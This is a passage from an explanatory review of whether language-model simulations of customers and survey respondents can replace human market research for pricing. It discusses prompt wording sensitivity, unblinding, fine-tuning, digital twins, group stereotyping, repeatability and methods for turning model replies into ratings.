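| Plus how hard the person finds it to spend money | 0.097 |
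| Plus ten more measures, such as risk aversion, financial literacy and concern for the environment | 0.203 |
| Plus five personality traits | 0.193 |

An error of 0.10 means the simulated share was off by 10 percentage points on average. Adding one relevant detail to the prompt more than halved the error, but adding ten more undid most of that improvement. The researchers added the details in only one order, so the test doesn't show whether the prompt had become too long or the later details were simply less relevant. A firm without human answers to compare against also wouldn't have known when to stop adding details.

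Extra detail can also create new ambiguities. Gui and Toubia give the example of a customer who has read an article about sugar and then sees regular Coke, with 39 grams of sugar per can, at $4.99 plus a soda tax. This prompt could come from different experiments, testing the effect of the price, the article or the sugar content.

*Can Generative AI Replace Market Research?* (Nelson, 2024) describes a similar failure with a real product. The Harris Poll surveyed 523 people about a premium brand sold at warehouse clubs such as Costco, then asked six language models for the best prices. In 81 percent of cases, the models recommended a price higher than the one from the survey, often by more than 25 percent. Nelson suspected that the models were relying on online prices, which are often higher than those at warehouse clubs. Adding real price data to the prompts made the answers more inconsistent.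 That data came from online sources, so it may have reinforced the wrong assumption about where the product was sold.

Another approach is to show the model two products in the same prompt and vary only the price difference, as Buecheler and colleagues did with headphones and coffee machines. The answer then doesn't depend on an assumed price for the competitor. The model may still treat a higher price as a sign of quality, and the comparison may give price more weight than it would have in a shop.

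### Telling the model how the price was chosen

Participants in experiments usually don't know what the researcher is varying. This practice, called blinding, prevents them from changing their behaviour to suit the study. Gui and Toubia argue that researchers running simulations should instead tell the model what is being varied, which they call unblinding. In their unblinded prompt, they told the model that it was an expert in predicting customer behaviour and that a customer was taking a survey in which the price was drawn at random from a stated range. They added that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the draw.

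They tested this on GPT-4o-mini as released and after fine-tuning it on human answers. In each fine-tuning test, they trained the model on three groups of products, such as drinks and snacks, and tested it on a fourth. They also fine-tuned versions on a mixture of the survey and 10,000 Amazon records, which included only purchases.

| Training | Average error, blinded question | Average error, unblinded question |
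|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey answers, blinded | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey answers, unblinded | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey answers and Amazon purchases, blinded | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey answers and Amazon purchases, unblinded | 0.145 | 0.120 |

The original error of 0.532 is so large that the model would have done better by predicting that 50 percent of people would buy every product at every price, since that prediction can never be off by more than 0.5. Unblinding reduced the error by a quarter, but the model was still off by about 40 percentage points on average.

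Fine-tuning reduced the error far more than unblinding did, so a firm with suitable survey data can expect most of its improvement to come from the data. After fine-tuning, the error was 0.134 when the training and the question were both blinded, and 0.113 when both were unblinded. Without fine-tuning, unblinding reduced the error by 1 percent to over 60 percent, depending on the model, in a series of OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1.

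Rewording the final question also prevented almost all of the damage from the Amazon records, without retraining. The records raised the fully blinded model's error from 0.134 to 0.233, but asking the same model an unblinded question lowered it to 0.126.

As with hypothetical surveys of people, a low average error doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how buyers respond to a price change. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that accurate predictions can still give a badly biased estimate of an effect if the model's errors vary with whatever the researcher is studying. Suppose that 80 percent of people would buy at $9 and 60 percent at $12. One model predicts 90 and 70 percent, and another predicts 70 percent at both prices. Both are off by 10 points at each price, but the first correctly predicts the 20-point drop, while the second predicts no drop.

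### Playing a customer or forecasting a survey

Besides explaining that the price was random, the unblinded prompt gave the price range and asked the model to answer as an expert on customers instead of as a customer. Prices ran from zero to twice the regular price, so the model could infer the regular price from the midpoint, while the human participants had to know or guess it. Some of the improvement may have come from this clue or from the new role.

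Kong and colleagues kept GPT-4o in the role of a participant but told it that the study used 11 price levels, from 0 to 200 percent of the regular price, and that it had been assigned a question in which the price was manipulated. With this prompt, the share of simulated customers who would buy fell from almost 100 percent at the lowest prices to around 40 percent at the highest. The model also treated a product priced at zero as free. Kong and colleagues report that describing the experiment also produced downward-sloping demand curves with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, so the prompt doesn't have to cast the model as a forecaster to get this result.

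But this simulated participant has information that no human participant had, including that the study is about price. A model trained on economics textbooks may then produce a falling curve by reproducing the textbook result. The corrected slope is therefore weak evidence of realistic behaviour. Gui and Toubia's error figures are stronger evidence, because the rule that demand falls with price isn't enough to predict how many people would buy cat food at $1.06.

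In more complicated experiments, describing the design wasn't enough to make GPT-4o reproduce human results. Kong and colleagues simulated a crowdfunding study in which inventors could promise investors a bonus if a project failed to reach its funding target. With human participants, good projects with a bonus were funded more often when the inventor had chosen to offer it than when it was assigned at random. GPT-4o produced the opposite result, with or without a description of the experiment. It matched the human result only after the researchers told it to update its beliefs with Bayes' rule and compare the expected value of each action.

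This remedy is hard to use in a new study. The researchers knew what reasoning to suggest because the published experiment had already shown why the bonuses worked. Someone testing a new theory about customers would risk writing the theory into the prompt and then finding it confirmed. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest basing such instructions on pilot studies with people.

Whether an unblinded model is still simulating a customer affects how a firm should use its answers. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes measurements, which must be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, from forecasts, which predict an outcome that hasn't happened yet. An unblinded model can forecast a survey's results without resembling anyone who might take it, just as a forecaster can predict an election without interviewing voters.

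A firm can reasonably use such forecasts, but it should judge them by how well the model predicted earlier surveys. Even a perfect forecast of a survey would include the survey's hypothetical bias.

### Blank lines and invisible characters

Even when a prompt states the choice clearly, its layout can change the answer. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) studies this with a choice between two flights. Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, and Flight B costs $350 and takes two. The current version tests four openly available models from 2026: Qwen 3.8 27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. Mohammadi read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so random variation between runs did not affect the results.

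Adding four invisible characters after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, making that flight its more likely choice. Adding a fifth lowered the probability to exactly 0.5. The table shows how other changes affected the smaller Gemma model.

| Change to the prompt | Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.915 |
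| Five blank lines after the question | 0.593 |
| "You are a consumer." added before the question | 0.562 |
| A description of a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices | Almost 1 |

When a model is asked to choose a flight, describing the traveler as budget-conscious should change its answer, but adding blank lines to the prompt should not. Adding "You are a consumer" should have little effect, because it gives almost no information about someone who is already choosing a flight. Asking the original question many times would not reveal sensitivity to irrelevant wording, because the probabilities of the model's answers stay the same until the text changes.

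Mohammadi chose the invisible characters and the five blank lines because their effects were striking, so those effects aren't typical. But for three of the four models, adding blank lines changed the probabilities in all 16 versions of the flight question, which covered every combination of the two prices and travel times.

### How much the wording matters compared with the price

Mohammadi compared the effect of small changes to the prompt with the effect of price. He made ten small edits to the flight question. Some replaced words, such as "costs" with "is priced at", and others changed only the spacing or punctuation. He also raised the price of Flight A from $200 to $350. He measured each effect in log-odds, a scale on which a change in probability from 50 to 73 percent is about 1 unit.

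The effects can't simply be added up, because the price increase has a different effect in the edited question than in the original. Mohammadi therefore used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method is to apply the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each change contributes. The table shows the Shapley values calculated from his results for Muse Glimmer, with the ten edits treated as a single change.

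| Order | Effect of the higher price | Effect of the ten edits | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price first | −3.25 | +1.25 | −2.00 |
| Edits first | −2.50 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −2.88 | +0.88 | −2.00 |

The price increase cut the probability of choosing Flight A from 44 to 3 percent with the original wording and from 56 to 10 percent with the edited wording. The edits alone reversed the model's choice at the original price, and they reduced the effect of the price increase, measured in log-odds, by about a quarter.

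Mohammadi then calculated a Shapley value for each edit and added up the absolute values, so that opposite effects did not cancel out. For Muse Glimmer and Qwen, the ten edits together had a larger effect than the $150 price change in half of the 16 versions of the question. For the two Gemma models, the price change had the larger effect in three quarters of the versions.

He also divided the credit for an answer among all the words and line breaks in the prompt. In Muse Glimmer's answer to the original question, the two prices and two travel times received 11 percent of the credit. The most influential part of the prompt was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer "A or B". Across the four models and three kinds of product, the median share of credit for the products' features ranged from under 10 percent to 40 percent.

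These shares are easy to misread. The flight question has 49 pieces, four of which are prices or travel times, so those four would have a combined share of 8 percent if every piece mattered equally. The shares also depend on how the words are grouped into pieces. Qwen's median share was 19 percent when each word counted separately but 65 percent when all the words other than the prices and travel times counted as one piece. The calculation also uses many prompts that no researcher would send, with most words replaced by underscores. The ten edits are more informative because a researcher might have written any version of that question.

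The models can use prices. Whenever one flight was better on one feature and at least as good on the other, all four models chose it with a probability above 90 percent. As with the biases towards "yes" and "no", wording is most likely to decide the choice when two options are similarly appealing.

### Testing a sales phrase

Firms might want to use simulated customers to choose between advertising phrases, but the effect of a phrase can depend on the rest of the prompt. Mohammadi changed "costs $200" to "costs only $200" in 1,024 versions of the flight question, one for every combination of the ten edits. Adding "only" made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions and less likely in 429, and had no effect in 248. A researcher who had tested just the original wording would have reported that the phrase worked.

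Buecheler and colleagues found that wording can also have a large effect when the facts are identical. One product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it. The models would accept one of the largest price premiums in the study for the product with the first description. People respond to this kind of framing too, so a simulated customer that ignored it would be less realistic. A firm would have to test the same two descriptions on people to learn whether the size of the effect is realistic.

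Mohammadi did not compare his models with people either. The models had to answer at once or with very little reasoning, and the largest had 31 billion parameters, so larger models that reason first may be less sensitive. The hotel study by Reusens and colleagues offers some support for this, since changes in presentation affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's values less than those of the two older models.

### Many defensible ways to run the same study

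Many versions of a prompt are reasonable, so a researcher can try several and keep the one that gives the result she hoped for. Mohammadi calls this prompt hacking and points out that it can happen without any intention to deceive. Rewriting a prompt until the answers "look right" is also prompt hacking.

Wording is only one of the choices researchers make when they simulate respondents. In *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models*, Cummins (2026) simulated the same respondents in 252 ways, varying the model, its settings, the format of the prompt and the amount of personal information. He compared the results with people's answers to two psychological questionnaires and checked whether each version ranked the participants correctly, reproduced the spread of their answers, and found the same correlation between the questionnaires. The 252 versions varied substantially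 on all three measures. Cummins concludes that when one version matches people in one study, researchers can't assume that a different version, or the same version in a different study, will also match them.

Mohammadi recommends deciding before the first run which prompt changes should affect the answer and which should not, then testing both kinds. Comparing two wordings of one question takes two prompts if the model's probabilities are available. Testing every combination of ten edits and a price change takes 2,048 prompts, and the word-by-word analysis takes about 50,000. For most pricing studies, a few alternative wordings of each question would be enough to show whether the result depends on the wording.

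### Repeatability and validity

A simulated survey is repeatable if running it again gives the same results, and valid if the results are true of people. Researchers can check repeatability without human data, so they may be tempted to treat it as evidence of quality.

Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke and colleagues measured both in a study of plant-based meat alternatives, summarised in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research centre's blog. They ran the same 123-variable survey in three weekly waves, each with a new human sample, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The table shows how often the results passed the researchers' tests of consistency between waves.

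| Respondents | Average pass rate between waves |
|---|---|
| Simulated, many generated by a single prompt | 0.59 |
| Simulated, generated one after another | 0.75 |
| Simulated, expanded from a varied set of personas | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The best method made simulated respondents' answers about as repeatable as people's. Agreement with the human answers improved much less, averaging below 0.50 in almost every synthetic condition. A firm that ran the best simulation three times would have seen similar results each time and could easily have concluded that they were right.

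Repeating a survey with new people is a partly independent check, because the second sample brings its own knowledge and experience. Repeating a simulation usually means asking the same model again, with the same errors. For an average of *n* separate answers, the expected squared error is

bias² + variance / *n*.

Collecting more answers reduces sampling error but not the bias caused by the prompt's wording. If the true share of buyers is 35 percent and a prompt makes the model answer yes half the time, increasing the sample from 50 answers to 5,000 cuts the standard error from about 7 percentage points to about 0.7. The estimate is still 15 points too high on average, but it looks more certain. GPT-3.5's precise but far too high value for the laptop projector was an error of this kind.

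The study of meat alternatives also found that demographics and broad preferences changed little from wave to wave, while product perceptions and the relationships between variables were much less stable. A demand curve is a relationship between price and purchase, so it may not be repeatable even if the simulated customers' ages and general tastes are.

Plausibility is a poor test of validity. Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) compared a survey of 420 Silicon Valley software developers with synthetic versions from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek 3.2. The synthetic answers were technically plausible but missed the survey's counterintuitive findings. A firm needs a survey most for findings like these, and someone who had only the synthetic answers would have had no reason to suspect they were missing.

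## Differences between people, and why they matter for prices

A firm can know its customers' average willingness to pay (WTP) exactly and still set the wrong price, because its income depends on how many people would pay at least the price it charges. That number can differ greatly between two groups with the same average WTP.

Suppose a firm sells a product that costs nothing to make. In one town everyone values it at $10. In another, half the people value it at $5 and half at $15, so the average is also $10. The table shows what the firm earns per person at three prices.

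| Price | Everyone values it at $10 | Half value it at $5, half at $15 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | $5 |
| $10 | $10 | $5 |
| $15 | $0 | $7.50 |

The best price is $10 in the first town and $15 in the second. If the simulated answers for the second town are all $10, the firm will charge $10 and earn a third less than it could have. Too much variety in the simulated answers can reduce earnings even more. If the answers for the first town are split between $5 and $15, the firm will charge $15 and sell nothing.

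With a production cost of *c*, the profit per person at price *p* is

(*p* − *c*) × *S*(*p*),

where *S*(*p*) is the share of people whose WTP is at least *p*. Higher costs make the same mistake more serious. If the product costs $9 to make, charging $10 in the second town earns 50 cents per person, while charging $15 earns $3.

### Lost variety and exaggerated group differences

A panel of simulated customers can lose variety, meaning that people with the same description answer too much alike. It can also exaggerate group differences, so that people with different descriptions, such as low and high incomes, answer too differently. Both problems can occur in the same panel and hide each other. In this invented example, the two income groups are the same size.

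| | Lower-income customers | Higher-income customers |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | Half would pay $5, half $15 | Half would pay $5, half $15 |
| Simulated people | All would pay $5 | All would pay $15 |

Statisticians divide the total variance of a set of answers into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group averages.

The sum is 25 + 0 for the real people and 0 + 25 for the simulated people, so the totals are equal. The overall demand curves are also the same. A firm that charges everyone the same price would correctly choose $15 and earn $7.50 per person.

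The firm would earn less if it used the simulation to set a separate price for each group, for example through a discount for people on low incomes, than if it offered no discount. It would charge the lower-income group $5 and the higher-income group $15, expecting to earn an average of $10 per person. But it would earn $5 per lower-income person and an average of $7.50 per higher-income person, or $6.25 per person overall.

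Persona prompts could easily produce this pattern. A prompt that gives a customer's income and little else makes the model rely mainly on income, while real people with the same income also differ in tastes, habits and what they already own. Some results described earlier fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 greatly exaggerated the effect of income on laptop valuations, and most language models in the flexible-work study switched to the standard job at almost the same pay cut every time. Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but not in the way people's answers vary.

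### What opinion surveys show about simulated groups

The broadest evidence on simulated groups comes from opinion surveys, which seldom ask about prices. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports a test by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew gave language models profiles of survey participants and compared the answers of these digital twins with the results of high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

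Pew found that simulated respondents tended both to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal (Smith, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, 2026). The two errors probably affected different questions, because groups can't differ much on a question that almost everyone answers the same way. If almost every simulated customer in a pricing survey said yes to $10 and no to $15, the results would miss the real customers who would refuse to pay $10 and those who would pay $15.

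*Necessary for What?* (2026) put real panel members' recorded characteristics into prompts and found that the models also made groups look more alike than they are. The models kept differences in people's circumstances but shrank or reversed differences in their attitudes, most sharply between religious and ethnic groups. If the same happens with prices, a model might correctly predict that richer customers can afford a product but get wrong which groups want it.

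Models seem to understate differences between groups on some topics and exaggerate them on others. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found this pattern when it compared three leading models with ten surveys from the US and Canada on seven topics, including health, employment and technology use. The models also rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A firm therefore can't correct these errors by shrinking every simulated group difference by the same percentage.

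Ratto also compared the models with a simple rule that gives every group the survey's average answer. This rule was more accurate than the models' answers for specific groups. For a firm, the equivalent rule is to ignore the simulated differences and charge everyone the same price. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Prices based on such answers could therefore be most wrong for the customers who are least likely to be able to afford them.

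*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) suggests one reason why models show group differences that people don't. It changed one demographic detail at a time and found that the models reacted to every detail, including ones with no corresponding effect in the human data. The simulated respondents also gave too narrow a range of answers and were too consistent across questions. Adding details to a persona can therefore make a panel look more diverse without making it more like the population.

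### Digital twins with 500 answers each

If a few demographic details produce stereotypes, more information about each person might help. Peng, Toubia and their colleagues tested this with digital twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions. The questions took an average of 145 minutes to answer and filled about 128,000 characters of text. They covered personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and demographics, and 40 were about prices.

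In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 1,784 of these people then took part in 19 new studies on subjects such as luxury goods, jobs and privacy. The researchers asked each person's twin the same questions and compared 164 outcomes. They also tested models that had less information, and answers drawn at random.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
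|---|---|---|
| None, with answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with answers from the language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. A model that gives everyone the same sensible answer can score well on this measure, since an answer near the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's. This is also why random answers scored 0.629. Using the extra answers about each person raised accuracy by only 0.002 over using demographics, which was not statistically significant.

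The correlation shows whether people who gave high answers had twins that also gave high answers. By this measure the full information did help, but a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. A firm might want to send a discount to the half of its customers who would pay least. If the human and simulated valuations both follow bell curves, a firm using twins with this correlation would put a customer in the correct half about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by tossing a coin.

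Earlier studies of digital twins reported much better results, partly because they used a different measure. Peng and colleagues cite a study that built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85 percent. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. For example, if people repeated their answers 80 percent of the time and their twins matched them 68 percent of the time, the relative accuracy would be 85 percent.

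That study also reported a higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person, not across people for each question. A twin can score well on that measure without capturing how people differ, because nearly everyone would pay more for a laptop than for a mug. To price the mug, a firm needs to know how people differ in what they would pay for it.

Peng and colleagues identify five distortions in their twins' answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes each one and tests whether better information reduces them. All five could affect choices about money, some more directly than others.

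- **Insufficient individuation:** The twins' answers vary too little and stay close to the underlying model's usual answer. A simulated demand curve would then drop too sharply around one price.
- **Stereotyping:** The answers are closer to those of a twin with only demographic details than to the real person's. This could mislead a firm that sets different prices for different groups.
- **Hyper-rationality:** The answers are more knowledgeable and rational than people's. Ana, the invented mug buyer, has never worked out that the mug would save her $12.50 a month. Her twin might do the calculation and agree to a price she would refuse.
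- **Representation bias:** The twins are more accurate for some groups than for others, so a firm could misjudge demand most among the customers it knows least about.
- **Ideological bias:** The answers lean in particular directions, such as towards more favourable views of technology. This could raise simulated demand for a new gadget but probably matters less for toothpaste.

The simulations in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports* did better than Peng and colleagues' twins on the first of these distortions. Simulations based on people's detailed accounts of themselves matched the participants' answers 70 to 73 percent of the time, more often than they matched the underlying model's answers. Simulations based on personas still stereotyped strongly, agreeing with a demographics-only simulation 75 percent of the time. Digital twins therefore don't have to lack individuality, and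 the kind of information they are based on may matter as much as the amount. But these agreement rates don't show whether the twins would rank customers correctly by willingness to pay.

Customers' views of new products may be especially difficult to simulate. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) reports four experiments by Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a business interest in the result. One simulation came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Questions about an unreleased product are more like the second kind, because nobody has published polls about it.

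### Predicting which heating people choose

Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, had more success predicting individuals' choices because they gave the models information about the same kind of choice. They used stated preferences about home heating from 561 people in the UK. In one experiment, people chose between a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and a heat pump, which differed in cost and emissions. Another experiment was about home insulation and similar improvements, and the third was about who owns and controls the heating. Each person made six choices in each experiment, and the models had to predict the sixth.

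DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, did best. The table shows its accuracy with different information in the prompt, averaged over the three experiments. It also shows the chi-square statistic, which is zero if the simulated and real choices have the same distribution. Here, a value above 5.99 indicates a significant difference.

| Information about the person | Correct choices | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|
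| Only the age and size of the home | 47% | 275 |
| Demographic details | 47% | 213 |
| Attitudes and values | 43% | 217 |
| The five earlier choices | 77% | 15 |
| All of these | 72% | 21 |

Guessing would have been right 33 percent of the time. A mixed logit model, which lets feature weights differ between people, was right 60 percent of the time. Earlier choices helped DeepSeek-R1 far more than demographics or attitudes did, probably because they show directly how a person trades cost against other features. The three other models were older or smaller, and none exceeded 51 percent.

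The result is useful to a firm that already has several answers from each customer, but someone still has to run a survey to collect the first five choices. Some of the 77 percent may also have come from people repeating their earlier choices. Wang and colleagues did not compare DeepSeek-R1 with a rule that predicts each person's most frequent earlier choice, and such a rule would work very well for people who always chose the gas boiler.

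Even with the earlier choices, the simulated distribution differed significantly from the real one. The models were biased against gas boilers and against leaving the home unimproved. Wang and colleagues suggest that social desirability bias may be the cause, since both options look bad for the environment. An energy company that used these forecasts would risk ordering too many heat pumps, even though the model predicted most individual choices correctly. The real participants paid nothing either, so their answers may also overstate demand for the greener options.

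### Pricing chocolate from simulated valuations

Firms don't necessarily need to predict each customer's willingness to pay (WTP) to set prices. In *LLM-SAA*, Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated WTP can lead to a good price even when it matches individual customers poorly. They judged each set of simulated answers by the profit that the resulting price would have earned from real people.

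The human data came from auctions of tablea, a Philippine chocolate product. People started with an ordinary tablea worth 44 pesos and bid to exchange it for a better one. These were Vickrey auctions, which give bidders a reason to bid truthfully. Baek and colleagues used 100 people's bids for each of six versions of the product, which differed in origin and in whether the label mentioned an award.

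Four language models, given the range of bids (0 to 100 pesos), estimated how much extra people would pay. In some tests the model answered as one customer at a time, with or without a persona. In others it listed five likely amounts and the probability of each. The researchers then calculated the most profitable price for the simulated customers and the profit it would have earned from the real ones. The table gives that profit as a share of the highest possible profit, averaged over the products and a range of production costs.

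| Source of the WTP estimates | Costs of 0–32 pesos | Costs of 0–66 pesos | Costs of 0–100 pesos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random amounts in the same range | 72% | 68% | 67% |
| GPT-4o with personas | 96% | 79% | 65% |
| GPT-5 mini, listing amounts and probabilities | 92% | 84% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 with personas | 93% | 68% | 46% |
| 5 real bids | 88% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 real bids | 90% | 87% | 79% |
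| 20 real bids | 94% | 91% | 86% |

At low costs, GPT-4o's simulated customers led to better prices than 20 real bids did. This is one of the most encouraging results for simulated WTP, because the bids involved real money and the prices were judged by profit. The advantage disappeared as costs rose. Over the widest range of costs, 18 of the 32 combinations of model and method did worse than random amounts.

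Pricing is harder when costs are high, because only the customers with the highest valuations are then worth selling to. If a tablea costs 90 pesos to make, the firm needs to know how many people would pay 100 or 120, and it doesn't matter whether the others would pay 50 or 70. An error in estimating what that small group would pay can eliminate the profit. The best method also changed with the cost, and a firm without any real bids would not have known which one to use.

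Much of the models' success came from naming round amounts that end in 0 or 5, as people often do. If 20 out of 100 people bid exactly 20 pesos extra, all 20 would buy at a total price of 64 pesos and none at 65. A firm therefore gains a lot by charging exactly the highest price that such a group will pay. The random amounts in the comparison were not round, so guessing at random among round numbers might have achieved part of the models' advantage without a language model. Demand may also drop less sharply at these prices in a shop, where customers respond to a price instead of naming one.

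Personas hardly helped the models predict individuals. On average, GPT-4o's answer for a persona was 22.44 pesos away from the WTP of the person the persona described and 23.11 pesos away from that of a randomly chosen person. At low costs, personas still slightly improved the profits from three of the four models. Baek and colleagues think personas help by making a model's answers cover more of the range found in the population.

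Standard measures of similarity would have hidden the models' usefulness for setting prices. The largest error in the predicted share of buyers at any price averaged 42 percentage points across the products for GPT-4o without personas, compared with 35 points for random amounts. Prices based on GPT-4o's predictions still earned 92 percent of the possible profit at low costs, compared with 72 percent for random amounts. Conversely, a nearly correct average can still lead to a different pricing outcome, as it did for the glass bottle described earlier.

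### When an average or a ranking is enough

Defenders of simulated customers can fairly reply that many decisions don't require a realistic population, and some don't even require a demand curve. Baek and colleagues conclude from their results that a simulation can be useful without imitating individuals accurately.

Average WTP is enough when the decision depends on a total and nobody has to set a price. A town considering a free park can compare the park's cost with the residents' total WTP, which is the average multiplied by the number of residents. If the average is $10 and the town has 1,000 residents, the total is $10,000, whether everyone would pay $10 or half would pay $5 and half $15. The town might still care who benefits.

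The average itself has to be accurate, though. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers calculate that an estimate with this much error is about as accurate as the average answer of ten people. For many products, a firm could survey ten people in an afternoon. Statistical corrections can improve simulated averages for the whole population or for subgroups, but they also require some human answers.

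A ranking is enough when a firm is choosing one of several options with the same cost and price, such as four flavours of one toothpaste. The firm only needs to know which flavour the most people would buy at that price. Ranking products by average WTP can give the wrong answer if the firm can also choose the price. Suppose everyone would pay $10 for product A, while half would pay $5 and half $17 for product B. Product B has the higher average, at $11, but earns at most $8.50 per person, compared with $10 for product A.

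Baek and colleagues used 600 Japanese people's preferences among ten kinds of sushi to test the value of a ranking. The task was to choose which kinds to offer in a limited space so that customers could get one they liked. The researchers scored each kind's popularity from the real preferences. When every kind took up the same space and there was room for two, choosing the two with the highest scores achieved 96 percent of the highest possible customer satisfaction.

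They then made the more popular kinds take up more space, in exact proportion to their scores. With room for about two kinds of average size, choosing by popularity achieved only 56 percent. Every selection that filled the space had the same total score, so the scores couldn't show which was best. The best selection depended on which kinds appealed to different customers, since a second favourite adds little if the same people like both. All the language models did better than the popularity scores in this test, with results from 65 to almost 100 percent. The scores came from the real customers' preferences, so even a simulation that reproduced the scores perfectly would have led to the same poor choice.

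## Methods for correcting simulated answers

Baek and colleagues could tell which simulated customers led to good chocolate prices only because they had real bids for comparison. Methods for correcting simulated answers differ mainly in how much such human data they need. Some change only the question or the form of the reply and need little or none. Others give the model human answers to learn from. Statistical corrections leave the model unchanged and adjust its results using a sample of people's answers to the same question.

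### Letting the model answer in words

Market researchers often ask people how likely they are to buy a product, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Language models use such scales badly. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025; not the Maier who studied advice about the £97 prize) asked GPT-4o to rate personal care products as a customer would. The model usually answered 3, sometimes 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5, while most people answered 4 or 5.

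*Plausible but Not Valid* finds a similar pull towards the centre of the scale and points out that correlations don't reveal it. If people rate three products 2, 3 and 4 and a model rates them 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, the correlation is perfect.

Maier's team let the model answer in words and then converted the words into ratings, a method they call semantic similarity rating:

1. The prompt describes a customer, shows the model a product and asks how likely the customer is to buy it. The model replies briefly in its own words.
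2. A second program, called an embedding model, turns the reply into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale.
3. The researchers calculate how similar the reply is to each statement, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers.
4. They subtract the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and divide each result by the total, which gives a probability for each rating.
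5. They repeat this with six sets of reference statements and average the probabilities.

Suppose a simulated customer replies, "I'd probably get it if my usual brand ran out." With invented similarities, the calculation for one set of statements looks like this:

| Rating | Similarity to the reply | After subtracting 0.50 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 5% |
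| 3 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 35% |

The average rating is 4.05. Without the subtraction, every rating would get between 19 and 21 percent, because embedding models place even opposite statements about buying close together.

The researchers tested the method on 57 surveys with a total of 9,300 US participants. Each survey was about a different product idea and had 150 to 400 participants. The table compares three ways of getting a rating from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study's headline figure of 90 percent comes from the "Ranking" measure. "Distribution" is 1 if the simulated and human ratings have the same distribution and 0 if they don't overlap at all.

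| How the model gave its rating | GPT-4o: ranking | GPT-4o: distribution | Gemini: ranking | Gemini: distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a number | 82% | 0.26 | 80% | 0.39 |
| In words, which the same model then turned into a number | 85% | 0.72 | 92% | 0.59 |
| In words, with semantic similarity rating | 90% | 0.88 | 91% | 0.80 |

### What "90 percent of test–retest reliability" means

The 90 percent is a ratio of two correlations across the 57 products, not the share of customers or ratings that the model predicted correctly. The correlation between the average human and average simulated ratings is divided by the correlation between the average ratings of two random halves of the human participants, which shows how well one group's ratings predict another's. If the two halves had a correlation of 0.80 and the simulation had a correlation of 0.72 with one of them, the result would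 be 0.72 ÷ 0.80, or 90 percent.

This benchmark is fairly lenient because averages from half a survey are noisier than averages from a whole one, which lowers the correlation between the halves. With all participants included, the correlation between GPT-4o's average ratings and people's was 0.72, so the simulated ratings accounted for about half of the variation between products.

That is still a good result, since the human averages were all close to 4 and hard to tell apart. A conventional machine learning program reached only 65 percent, even after training on half of the surveys. A company with 57 ideas and the budget to survey people about only ten of them could reasonably use the method to choose which ten.

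The realistic distribution of ratings is less impressive, because ratings can be distributed realistically while containing almost no information about which products people preferred. When the researchers left out all details about the customer, the similarity between Gemini's distribution and that of a human panel rose from 0.80 to 0.91, but its ranking score fell from 91 to 16 percent. Converting replies to ratings probably creates some of the spread, because it divides even a firm reply between several ratings.

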